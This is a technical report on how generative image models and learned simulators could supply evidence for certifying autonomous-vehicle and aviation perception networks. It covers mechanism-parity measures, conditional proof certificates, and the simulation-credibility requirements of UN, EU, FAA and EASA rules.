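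NVIDIA has compared driving results between two of its simulators, OmniDreams and NuRec, which rebuilds recorded scenes. Four driving systems ranked in the same order in both across 501 scenes. NVIDIA treats NuRec as a stand-in for reality. This is reasonable near the recorded path, and NVIDIA counted collisions and other incidents only when the car was within 4 metres of it. But three of the four systems were the same software with four cameras, two cameras and one, and almost any usable simulator should rank those three correctly. Farther from the path, where a generative model is supposed to have the advantage, the evidence is that OmniDreams had a better FVD than NuRec, and FVD belongs to L0.

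Robotics researchers have gone further, since a robot arm can repeat a task cheaply and safely. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight control policies in a learned simulator and produced a ranking close to that of a public leaderboard based on real robots. The agreement improved with more trials. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real performance correlated strongly on four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. The researchers correctly say that this bias doesn't matter for comparing policies, but it would matter in a safety case, for the same reason as the optimistic noise model for the racing car. They also drew the starting positions from the simulator's training distribution, so the result holds only within the range they would have to declare under L2.

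### Whether a network relies on the same evidence

Comparing only a network's outputs on real and generated images can miss that it reached the same output for different reasons. Suppose a network steers correctly on a real road because it uses the lane edges, but steers correctly on a generated road because it uses a pattern in the sky that the generator happens to produce on bends. Someone who compares only the steering angles will conclude that the generated image is a good substitute for the real one. A test on the next generated image, with a different sky, may then give a result unrelated to real driving.

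Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, try to measure this. For each image they look for the smallest change that would alter the network's output by a set amount. Let x be the image, x′ the altered image, s(x′) the network's output and s* the target output, which differs from the original output by 0.1. A search over the pixels tries to minimize

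(9) (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term moves the output towards the target. The second keeps the change small, and the third, called total variation, discourages speckled changes. Safaei and colleagues keep the altered image closest to the original among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended change in output. The counterfactual map shows the size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colours. Pixels with high values are the ones that were most effective to alter in the search.

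To compare a real image with its synthetic counterpart, they reduce both maps, M and M′, to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and take the mean squared difference:

(10) D = (1/256) Σ (Mᵢ − M′ᵢ)²

This measure is called Decisive-Feature Fidelity, although a lower value means a closer match. In the steering example, one map would be bright along the lane edges and the other in the sky, so D would be large. A second version uses another network to label the cells as road, sky, pole and so on, and compares the average map value for each label. An engineer can then see which objects have gained or lost influence. Across the study, poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to lose influence in the synthetic images.

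### Weak correlations and a planted shortcut

Safaei and colleagues trained ten image generators that differed in what the training rewarded. One learned only to reproduce its target images. The other nine were also rewarded for preserving a perception network's output, its counterfactual map or the map's object averages. The three perception networks estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The test used 96 matched pairs from the KITTI driving dataset and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-rendered copy of some of its drives.

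Agreement in output was a poor sign that the network relied on the same evidence. A good sign would have a rank correlation with map distance close to −1. The correlation was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where closer agreement in output went with slightly less similar maps. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, all three correlations were between −0.08 and 0. Standard measures of visual similarity did little better in most cases, though on the new scenes structural similarity had a correlation of −0.41 with map distance for the drivable area.

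The study also counts cases where a generated image looked good and preserved the output but had a very different map. There were 426 among 2,880 combinations of image pair, generator and network. About 389 would occur by chance if the measures were unrelated, so the excess is statistically detectable but small. The count therefore adds little to the correlations, though engineers can inspect the individual cases.

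A weak correlation could also mean that the map distance measures nothing useful. To test this, Safaei and colleagues made two copies of the steering network. They trained one to steer by a small patch in the image corner whose brightness encoded the steering angle. They trained the other with similar patches that carried no information, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to encode the original network's output, and both copies matched that output equally well. The patch-reliant copy's map was 3.5 times as concentrated on the patch as chance would predict, while the road-reliant copy's was below chance. The distance from the original network's map was 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the patch-reliant copy and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the road-reliant copy.

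This is good evidence that the map can locate a shortcut that output agreement misses. But the control compares different networks on the same image, whereas the intended use compares the same network on different images. An earlier attempt to plant a shortcut in the synthetic images, with a simpler version of the search, produced no significant response. A rough comparison with the control also makes the main result less worrying, because the average map distance for steering with the plainest of the ten generators was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about the same as for the copy that still used the road.

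Another reason for caution is that the maps can depend on the explanation method. When Safaei and colleagues recomputed them with a different method, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The planted shortcut worked only for the steering network, so no network has both a successful control and agreement between methods. The generators were also poor by ordinary standards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average agreement between outputs on real and generated images was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Most projects would reject such generators without needing a map, and the correlations might be different among generators that preserve the output well.

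The study's evidence about visual quality is also indirect. The generators learned to reproduce Virtual KITTI's rendered images, and the visual scores measure how closely they did so, but the output and map comparisons use the real photographs. A low correlation between visual score and map distance therefore shows only that resembling the rendering doesn't ensure similar maps. A score that measured resemblance to the photograph might correlate more strongly with map distance.

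Safaei and colleagues also tried to use the map distance to improve the generators, but failed. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the nine specially trained generators had significantly better maps than the plain one for any of the three networks. Three of the nine, all trained to suit the steering network, produced images that barely resembled their targets. An earlier study by several of the same researchers had found an improvement with a lighter adjustment of the generator, so the idea may still work in another form. The sample of 96 pairs was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. For now, a project can use the measure to find suspicious images but has no reliable way to train a generator to avoid producing them. Finding them is quick, since one map takes about a second and the whole comparison took about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor.

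### Adequacy for one network and one use

The same study contains clearer evidence that a generator can suit one network but not another. The table compares the plain generator with one that Safaei and colleagues trained to preserve the steering network's maps.

| Measure | Better if | Plain generator | Steering-map generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pixel error against the target image | lower | 0.092 | 0.288 |
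| Agreement in steering angle | higher | 0.359 | 0.245 |
| Agreement in drivable area | higher | 0.384 | 0.583 |
| Agreement in lane lines | higher | 0.114 | 0.160 |

Of the ten generators, the plain one came closest to its targets and the steering-map one was the farthest away. But for the drivable area, the plain generator had the worst agreement and the steering-map generator had the best. The steering-map generator also had the best agreement for lane lines, but the worst for steering, which it was supposed to help. No single ranking would be right for all three networks, so a supplier's statement that its generator is "validated" means little unless the supplier names the network and the output it compared.

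The choice of model also depends on the use. Based on the 400 clips, a team might have reason to prefer Vista for single test images, but should prefer Epona for letting software drive, if it uses either model.

Despite this, coverage evidence can still survive the retraining of a network, as stated earlier, if the project has a proof of the form (1*), that the network is correct on every image within distance r of a generated one. Such a proof applies whatever parts of the image the network relies on, so a real image within r needs no matching map. But it is hard to prove for a useful r. For the plain generator in this study, the average error corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 170 over 1.4 million pixel values, and that is only the distance to the rendering. A verifier is unlikely to be able to cover a neighbourhood that large, which would include images with cars added or removed.

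With the 128-pixel taxiing images, a project can hope for coverage evidence that doesn't depend on the network. With full-size road images, it will probably have to compare the network's outputs on real and generated images instead, and repeat the comparison for every new version of the network. Map distances would be a useful warning in that comparison. Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large distance as a reason to question the simulated evidence, but a small one as removing only one source of doubt, and they state that the method is not a safety certificate.

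### The levels applied to a single-image certificate

Oefinger and colleagues wrote their levels for simulators that run over time. They mention deterministic world models for formal proof only as a complementary approach. Several of the levels can also apply to a certificate about single images, with some changes.

L0 matters least, since extra unrealistic images don't make a proof unsound.

L1 becomes a requirement that the generated image depict the state the engineer entered. A generator that draws nearly the same runway for 2 metres and 4 metres from the centreline fails this requirement, even if every image looks like a photograph. The OmniDreams detector test is a version of this check, but it relies on another learned network. Comparing generated images with real ones taken at recorded positions would be better evidence.

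The declared conditions in L2 apply in full. They correspond to the range of generator inputs in the proof and to evidence about which real images lie near the set of images those inputs produce. The requirement to refuse unfamiliar inputs corresponds to a runtime check like SMIRK's autoencoder, with the same risk of rejecting a road worker whom the network would have detected. The time limit has no equivalent for a single image. In the taxiing proof, the generator creates each image anew from the aircraft's state, so errors don't build up from frame to frame as they do in generated video.

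L3 is easier to meet for a certificate than for a world model, if someone records real failures. When the network errs on a real image, engineers can search for the closest generated image of the same state. If that image is farther than r from the real one, the generator's coverage was inadequate. If it is within r, the proof, its implementation or the recorded state must be wrong, because a correct proof rules out the error. A world model's failures can't be sorted this way, because it comes with no exact claim that a failure could contradict.

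L4 needs the largest change, because a correlation across several versions of the software can't support a claim about every image in a set. The corresponding test for a certificate is to collect real images within r of the generated set and count the network's errors on them. A single confirmed error refutes the argument. This test checks the proof and the labels together, but it leaves out images beyond r, so a team could pass it with a generator that covers only a small part of what the camera sees.

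## What vehicle regulators ask of simulation

The levels that Oefinger and colleagues propose for world models have no legal force. A manufacturer that wants to sell driverless vehicles in Europe must convince an approval authority, and European Union law sets out how the authority should judge a simulation. New United Nations rules also require credible simulation and will apply in many more countries. A certificate that depends on a generator could count towards an approval only if the generator fits into such procedures.

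### Regulation No. 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

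In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. They have six months to object, and unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The GTR has no such date, but each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

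The main duties are much the same. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a set of company processes covering the driving system's whole life. It must also write a safety case, and monitor and report on its vehicles after sale. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the GTR, requires validation to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that when the drafts reached WP.29 in March, the drafting group's co-chair explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

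The rules also require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, this means that simulation toolchains must be credible and their limitations understood, and that authorities may require audits or more tests. A toolchain is the combination of simulation tools a manufacturer uses to validate the driving system. For a conditional certificate, the toolchain would include the generator, whose limitations are the conditions without coverage evidence and the input values outside the proof.

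### Confirmatory tests by the authority

A guidance document will explain how to apply both texts. Its May 2026 draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers the credibility of simulation. It offers explanations and examples but adds no obligations. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party revised the draft in September, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027.

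Two proposals from April 2026, neither adopted, deal with confirmatory testing, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's evidence with further tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would let the assessor run these tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability, and choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. SAE's *ADS* (2026), from an engineering standards body, would let the assessor request evidence about situations the manufacturer hadn't tested, as long as the variations were reasonable and compatible with the toolchain's limitations.

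That last condition could favour a poor generator. If the generator can't produce a wet road, no virtual test will include one, and the assessor has to notice the omission and request a test on a wet track.

Virtual confirmatory tests are also of little use for checking a certificate. If the proof is correct, the network will pass every test on an image inside the proved set, whether or not such images resemble the road. The assessor would learn more by photographing a real stopped car at a measured distance and checking whether any generated image of that state lies within r of the photograph.

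### The credibility assessment in EU law

The EU's procedure for assessing simulations is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it to add technical requirements for valet parking but left the assessment of simulations unchanged.

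The assessment covers what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD and the purpose. It sets an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence. This envelope resembles the declared range in Oefinger and colleagues' second level, but an authority examines the documents behind it. The manufacturer collects these documents in a "simulation handbook" and maintains it for as long as the simulation is in use.

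Simulation alone isn't enough for approval. The authority must also conduct or witness physical tests. Where relevant to the operational design domain, these include a test with a pedestrian target crossing the lane at 5 km/h. A conditional certificate could therefore add to the physical evidence but not replace it.

UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has a parallel annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, although the systems it covers leave the driver responsible for the vehicle at all times. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has also written technical guidance on the EU assessment.

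How much of the procedure applies depends on how critical the simulation is, which the assessor judges by the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, others need it at the assessor's discretion, and the rest are exempt. A generator that only helps engineers find faults might be left to the assessor's discretion, but one used to prove that the car detects pedestrians should get the full assessment.

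### Records, scope and sensitivity

Much of the assessment applies to a generator with little change. The left column below summarizes requirements of the EU regulation, and the right column applies them to a generator.

| Requirement for the simulation | Application to an image generator |
|---|---|
| Store each version that produced certification data, and trace the data to it | Keep the weights, the input ranges and the image processing together with the proof |
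| Justify confidence in inputs from outside organizations | Obtain evidence about the training images of a downloaded generator |
| Show that the validation data cover the functions the simulation stands in for | Record the place, date, light and weather of every coverage image |
| Make random models repeatable | Save the latent values, so that anyone can produce the same image again |
| State the assumptions, the limitations and the fidelity required | List the conditions the generator can't draw, and explain the choice of r |
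| Justify the tolerance between simulation and reality for the test objective | Derive r and ε from the safety target |

The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate and use the simulation are adequately trained. If the simulation uses a generative model, they would need to know, for example, how little variation the latent range of ±0.01 in the braking proof allows.

The regulation places sensitivity analysis under verification and asks the manufacturer to identify the most critical parameters by techniques such as perturbation. This analysis may be the most useful step for a generator. The engineer perturbs each input and measures how much the output changes. If changing a latent variable leaves the image almost the same, either the variable is redundant or the generator has undergone mode collapse. If a small change in the sun's altitude moves the lane markings, the generator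 has mixed up lighting and geometry. A Lipschitz bound would also cover perturbations the engineer did not try.

### Comparison with recordings

Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the metrics and defines how closely the two must agree. The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool. The regulation allows the manufacturer to validate a camera model separately, together with the environment model, or as part of the whole system. It gives detection rate, speed, time to collision and the start of braking as example metrics.

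This suits a generator well, since a team can drive towards a stopped car, record the images, and feed the recorded and generated images to the same network. But all these metrics describe detection or behaviour, and teams usually report such comparisons as averages. Suppose, for illustration, that braking on the recorded and generated images starts 0.04 seconds apart in 99 runs and one second apart in another. The average difference is 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres. In the one bad run, it travels 14 metres. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that an average error of 0.7 metres is acceptable for a test campaign that compares software versions. But a certificate makes a claim about every image in a set, so the bad run matters more than the average.

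The list of metrics is open, so a manufacturer could add the share of real images farther than r from the generated set. The assessment would not require this figure, and an assessor would have to know that a proof needs it to ask for it.

### Code verification without a specification

Verification under the regulation means checking that a simulation complies with its specifications, as set out in its conceptual and mathematical models. In a conventional camera simulator, an engineer writes an equation for lens distortion, and a tester compares the program's output with the exact solution. A learned generator has no such equation, so code verification, like tool qualification, can show that the software works but not that the runway it generates looks right.

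Geometry is a partial exception because it has an exact solution. If the camera's position and lens are known, the laws of perspective determine where the centreline should appear for an aircraft 3 metres to the left. A tester can measure the line in the generated image and compare it with the calculated position. This checks that the image depicts the requested state, which the adequacy claim requires. No such formula exists for how worn paint or glare on wet concrete should look.

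The manufacturer must also explore the inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. Katz and colleagues did something like this when they found artefacts and reduced the latent range to ±0.8. With two latent variables, a grid of 100 values each gives 10,000 images per aircraft state, which a program can screen. With the 64 latent variables that Ma and colleagues tried, even two values each would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ images. The regulation suggests coverage metrics for combinations of parameters, but with 64 variables any such metric would have to leave out nearly all the combinations.

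The regulation also requires estimates of numerical errors, such as those from rounding. These errors are small for a generator, but they matter to a proof because the verifier may calculate at a different precision from the program that draws the images for the coverage test. The two would then be using slightly different generators, and the difference can be added to r.

### Conditions nobody has recorded

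The regulation requires the validation scenarios to cover the operational design domain as far as possible and to be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". It is reasonable to expect this when simulating a vehicle's brakes, because the equation that gives the stopping distance at 50 km/h also holds at 60 km/h, with some correction for heat and tyres. A learned generator has no such equation to support its accuracy outside the recorded conditions.

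Akinwande and colleagues trained their colour generator on drives with 240 different sun altitudes between 0° and 90°. To test whether the generator can fill a gap between recorded conditions, a team could leave out every drive with the sun between 20° and 25°, retrain, and measure the error on those drives. Leaving out everything below 5° is a harder test, because the generator then has to extend beyond its data. If the error rises sharply there, the team has good reason to end the envelope at the lowest altitude it has recorded. Neither test covers snow, because the generator has no input for it.

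The regulation's definition of critical scenarios covers conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" and gives heavy rain and low sun that causes camera glare as examples of environmental conditions. A generator trained on ordinary driving is likely to be weakest in these conditions. The manufacturer can record them, which may take years, or exclude them from the simulation's envelope and support the claim in another way. The valet-parking amendment describes a physical alternative. The tester randomly places objects with weak contrast, reflective surfaces or other properties that challenge the sensors in the vehicle's path. This test covers only a few objects, but it requires no argument that they resemble real ones.

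### Uncertainty in images

In the last step, the manufacturer estimates how far the simulation's results could be wrong. It first characterizes the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the modelling assumptions. It then propagates these uncertainties through the toolchain to the results and adds safety margins where needed. A stopping distance, for example, can be reported as 31 metres, give or take 2.

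An image is harder, because an error in one pixel is usually related to errors in others. In an invented example with the 8-by-16 taxiing image, a centreline one pixel wide runs through all eight rows and differs from the asphalt by 0.5. If the generator draws it one column too far right, 16 pixels change by 0.5 each, a distance of 0.5 × √16 = 2. Random noise with a typical size of 0.18 per pixel gives the same distance. An error bar on each pixel can't distinguish the two, even though the noise may hardly affect the network's estimate and the shifted line makes the aircraft appear to be in a different position.

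The regulation also requires a distribution or confidence interval for critical parameters that the manufacturer can't determine exactly. But intervals for a network's individual weights would mean very little, since quite different weights can produce the same images. A more sensible method is to train the generator several times from different random starts and compare the images or, better, the steering commands that result from them. For modelling assumptions, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, so on the taxiing task a team could compare the GAN with the world model.

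Both comparisons would understate the uncertainty, because generators trained on the same images share any gaps in them. The regulation calls for manufacturers to distinguish variability that they can only estimate, such as camera noise, from uncertainty that they could reduce by learning more, such as that caused by having no training images with a low sun.

In a certificate, the team can add a safety margin by increasing r, or by widening the steering intervals as in the taxiing example, and repeating the proof. The right size for the margin is an open question even for conventional simulators. WP.29 is considering virtual testing as an option in other vehicle regulations, and UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that most participants in a May 2026 workshop wanted to build on the automated-driving rules. Uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility still needed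 agreement. A later status report, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the same three among the outstanding issues, along with the qualifications that authorities and their technical services should have.

### Learned simulators and proofs in the legal texts

The EU's credibility assessment does not mention learned simulators or formal proofs, but its requirements apply to any simulation model used in validation. It defines a model as any "description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process", which includes a trained generator. A manufacturer could hardly argue that its generator is exempt because it was trained instead of programmed.

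The regulation is less clear about the proof. It defines virtual testing as testing a system with simulation models, and a proof over infinitely many images isn't testing in the usual sense. The manufacturer also has to describe its approach to verification and validation and the methods and tools it used, and it could include the proof there, since the heading allows for "software, laboratory, others". The regulation doesn't specify whether an authority should give the proof any weight.

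The UN texts may become more specific. A UNECE file list for the draft GTR includes a paper clarifying the draft's statement on artificial intelligence. A WP.29 group is also preparing a reference document on AI, due in June 2027, and is compiling definitions, use cases and literature on vehicle safety systems that use AI. However, rules about AI that drives a car would not necessarily cover the use of AI to produce evidence about the car.

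In-service reporting offers a later check on the generator. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must report every year and demonstrate that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the pre-sale assessment. It also reports newly identified scenarios that are relevant to safety. A type of glare that the generator can't produce might count as one, but the manufacturer would first have to be looking for images the generator doesn't cover. The list of reportable occurrences doesn't mention such images, so the manufacturer would have to adopt the indicator described under UL 4600 voluntarily.

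### Flexible criteria, fixed criteria and the American position

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, supports the GTR but calls its section on simulation credibility "extremely prescriptive". In some cases the section covers even the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance wants requirements to be scaled to the risk and manufacturers to be free to decide how to meet them. It also complains that the section gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could continue with no defined end.

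These complaints are compatible because a rule can leave the method open and still specify the required result, and the Alliance asks for objective metrics and acceptance criteria based on scenarios. Its criticism is somewhat justified for generative models, because a rule about staff qualifications would not have revealed that a recall figure came from training images.

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, also wants objective criteria. It considers the GTR's standard of a "competent and careful human driver" insufficient unless regulators say how to measure it. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect other road users as well as a human would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. It disagrees with the manufacturers mainly about who should assess safety cases. It wants independent assessment,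 because otherwise safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance replies in effect that third-party review doesn't remove subjectivity and that outside testers may lack the technical capacity.

Neither organization proposes a numerical threshold for simulation fidelity. A fixed limit on pixel error would be a bad choice because, in the wet-road example, an image with a stopped car lay well within the permitted distance of an image without one. A limit on missed vehicles per approach would be closer to what matters, and the manufacturer could support it by testing, proof or both. Independently checking coverage seems more feasible than the Alliance's remark about capacity suggests. The assessor needs a camera, accurate positions and a program that searches for the closest generated image, but doesn't need to understand how the verifier works.

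The United States has taken part in the UN work without committing to adopt the result. In January, NHTSA, the American vehicle-safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft, including on conflicts with existing federal standards (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). UN News lists the country among the rules' supporters. In a later notice, NHTSA seeks comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially. The agency has also told Congress that it is researching how to verify and validate simulation models of driving systems.

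The GTR's provisions on simulation would be difficult to turn into an American safety standard. The Alliance points out that federal law requires such standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. In an EU-style credibility assessment, the manufacturer defines how closely the simulation must match reality, and an authority judges its reasons. Under self-certification, no authority reviews those reasons before the vehicle is sold. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA put procedural and documentation duties in a separate regulation instead of a safety standard. Consumer Reports would accept a safety case only alongside enforceable standards, and with independent verification of its claims.

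## What aviation regulators ask of assumptions, tools and synthetic data

European vehicle law leaves open how much weight an authority should give a proof. The aviation industry settled this question for conventional aircraft software in 2011, when the standards organizations RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) issued DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and DO-333, its supplement on formal methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept these documents as a way to show that software complies with their rules. The documents are meant for software written by people, but their treatment of assumptions and tools fits a generative model surprisingly well.

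### Assumptions behind a proof

DO-333 lets a developer use proof in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify the claim that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. DO-333 gives assumptions about the target computer and the range of the data as examples.

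Suppose a proof about a conventional autopilot assumes that the measured airspeed is between 0 and 500 knots. The developer can justify this assumption from the sensor's specification, or add a line of code that rejects any other value. The added code guarantees that the assumption holds for every airspeed measurement the autopilot acts on.

A conditional certificate assumes that each camera image lies within distance r of a generated image of the same state. No camera specification states this. A program could partly check the assumption by searching for a close generated image and rejecting the camera image if it finds none within r. An incomplete search can cause unnecessary rejections, but it can't make the program accept an image that is too far from every generated one. However, the program has no access to the aircraft's true state, so it can't check that the generated image shows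 the same state. It also leaves the aircraft without guidance whenever it rejects an image. The developer would therefore need evidence that the states match, and would have to show that the aircraft can cope with the rejections.

DO-333 requires a team to describe and justify the assumptions of its proof. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is less strict, because it lets a team state an assumption in an oval without supporting it. A team that only copies its assumptions into these ovals therefore hasn't met DO-333's requirement to justify them.

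### Tools whose output nobody checks

Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 describes how. The effort required depends on the damage a fault in the tool could do, and ranges from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the most demanding, to TQL-5. The first two columns below give the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The examples in the third column are not from the standards.

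| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It inserts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | A program that translates the trained network into flight code |
| It misses an error, and the developer uses its result to drop some other activity | TQL-4 | A verifier whose proof replaces part of the flight testing |
| It misses an error, and the developer drops nothing else | TQL-5 | A verifier that a team uses alongside full testing |

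A generator that supplies the input set for a proof belongs in the second or third row, with the verifier. If its images are also used to train the perception network, a fault in them could end up in the network's weights, and an authority might reasonably put the generator in the first row.

The qualification levels for verification tools are low because other activities may catch what the tool misses. At TQL-5, the user specifies what the tool must do in the project and shows that it does so, without needing to know how the supplier developed it. For a generator, the requirement might be that it draws a 128-pixel image for any position and heading on the runway. A poor generator could meet this requirement, so, as under ISO 26262, qualification can't replace the adequacy claim. Qualification must be repeated when the generator's weights change, but the assumption may become false even if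 the tool stays the same, for example when the runway is repainted.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool that uses AI may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the organization should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

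This would treat the two halves of a conditional certificate differently. Some verifiers can write out their proof step by step so that a small independent program can check it, and these might not need qualification. The generator would still need it, because its output is an infinite set of images. People can inspect only a sample of them, and inspecting generated images would not reveal which ones are missing.

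### Learning assurance

Reviewers cannot trace a weight in a neural network back to a requirement, as they can with each piece of code in conventional software. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which they examine the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model instead.

EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper isn't binding, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them as a team (Level 2). Its worked examples include an automatic taxiing system from Boeing and a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean, so EASA has already considered the kind of function the taxiing certificate concerns.

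The developer first defines the ODD. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the learned component's ODD must also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's newest draft, explains that the ODD matters so much to the agency because it serves as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. A reviewer can at least establish whether an output came from conditions the developer had declared.

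This means the ODD should determine the ranges of the generator's inputs, not the reverse. If the declared conditions include wet runways and the generator has no input for water, the developer needs to show that its latent variables still produce wet runways, or cover wet runways with other evidence.

EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD to the extent the developer has specified, and representative if their main characteristics are distributed as they will be in operation. Completeness corresponds to a generator's coverage, and representativeness to the frequencies needed to estimate a failure rate. A set of landing images can have either property without the other. For example, one hundred images from each of twenty kinds of weather would be complete, but not representative of an airport where it is nearly always sunny.

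### Independent images and the limits of generalization

The data also have to be split into separate sets for training, validation and testing. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat compared EASA's first draft, from 2021, with research at NASA and found that keeping these sets independent is harder than it looks when the data are video. Frames taken moments apart are nearly identical. If they are assigned to the sets at random, the test set will contain close copies of training images, and the test will greatly overstate the network's accuracy.

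If a random fifth of the frames in a landing video go into the test set, about 96% of test frames will sit next to a training frame, because the chance that both neighbours are also test frames is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. At 30 frames a second, adjacent frames are a thirtieth of a second apart. Brat's group instead assigned whole blocks of video to each set and discarded the edges of the test blocks. A team that measures a generator's coverage should do the same, because a generator can match a held-out frame by reproducing the training frame next to it.

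The 2021 draft also called for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", meaning a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. Brat objects that the suggested methods assume the training, test and operational data all come from one distribution. This may be true of flight telemetry, which airlines record in huge quantities, but it probably isn't true of runway images, where making that assumption would lead to serious overconfidence. The NASA group built a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training set, and looked for the point where performance dropped.

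The same idea would work for a generator. An engineer could measure coverage at the training airport in the same month, then in another season, then at an airport with similar markings, and finally at one with different markings. A steep fall in coverage between two steps shows where the adequacy claim should stop, which a single recall figure can't show.

NASA's work also suggests a different way to define the input set of a proof. The tool Prophecy examines a trained network and infers likely rules of the form "if the input satisfies σ, the output satisfies P", then tries to prove them. σ comes from the network under test instead of from a generator. A program can evaluate σ on any camera image, so the share of real images outside the proved set is easy to measure without a search for a closest match or a distance r. But P describes only the output. A rule may guarantee that the network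 reports "left of the centreline" for every image satisfying σ, and some of those images may still show an aircraft on the right. Measuring how often that happens would require labelled images.

Neither approach has an officially prescribed method. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project looked for concrete ways to satisfy the learning assurance objectives, and dealt with generalization, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A developer with a conditional certificate would have to propose its own measure of coverage and persuade the agency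 to accept it.

### The 2025 proposal and what followed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first step from guidance towards rules on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the NPA covers Level 1 and 2 AI and leaves generative AI for later. It's unclear how far that exclusion affects a generator that is used only to produce evidence and isn't installed on the aircraft.

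EASA's proposal, as the agency explains it in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would require an organization to define the operational domain of each system and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions there. The organization must be able to trace the data, keep the sets independent and control their quality. Once the system is in service, the organization must monitor measurable performance indicators. The system may not keep learning in operation, so any update must go through a documented change process.

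These requirements don't distinguish between camera images and synthetic ones, so a generator's developer would have to demonstrate that the synthetic images accurately represent operating conditions. A developer could fill a gap in the training data with synthetic images and use real test images to check whether that worked. If the test images are synthetic too, the developer can't tell from the data whether either set represents the runway.

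Aviation has more experience with simulation in other fields. EUROCAE's *ED-342* sets out a structured approach to using simulation as a means of compliance for the handling qualities of vertical take-off and landing aircraft. This precedent is only partly encouraging for generative models, because flight simulations use equations of motion, which a learned image generator lacks.

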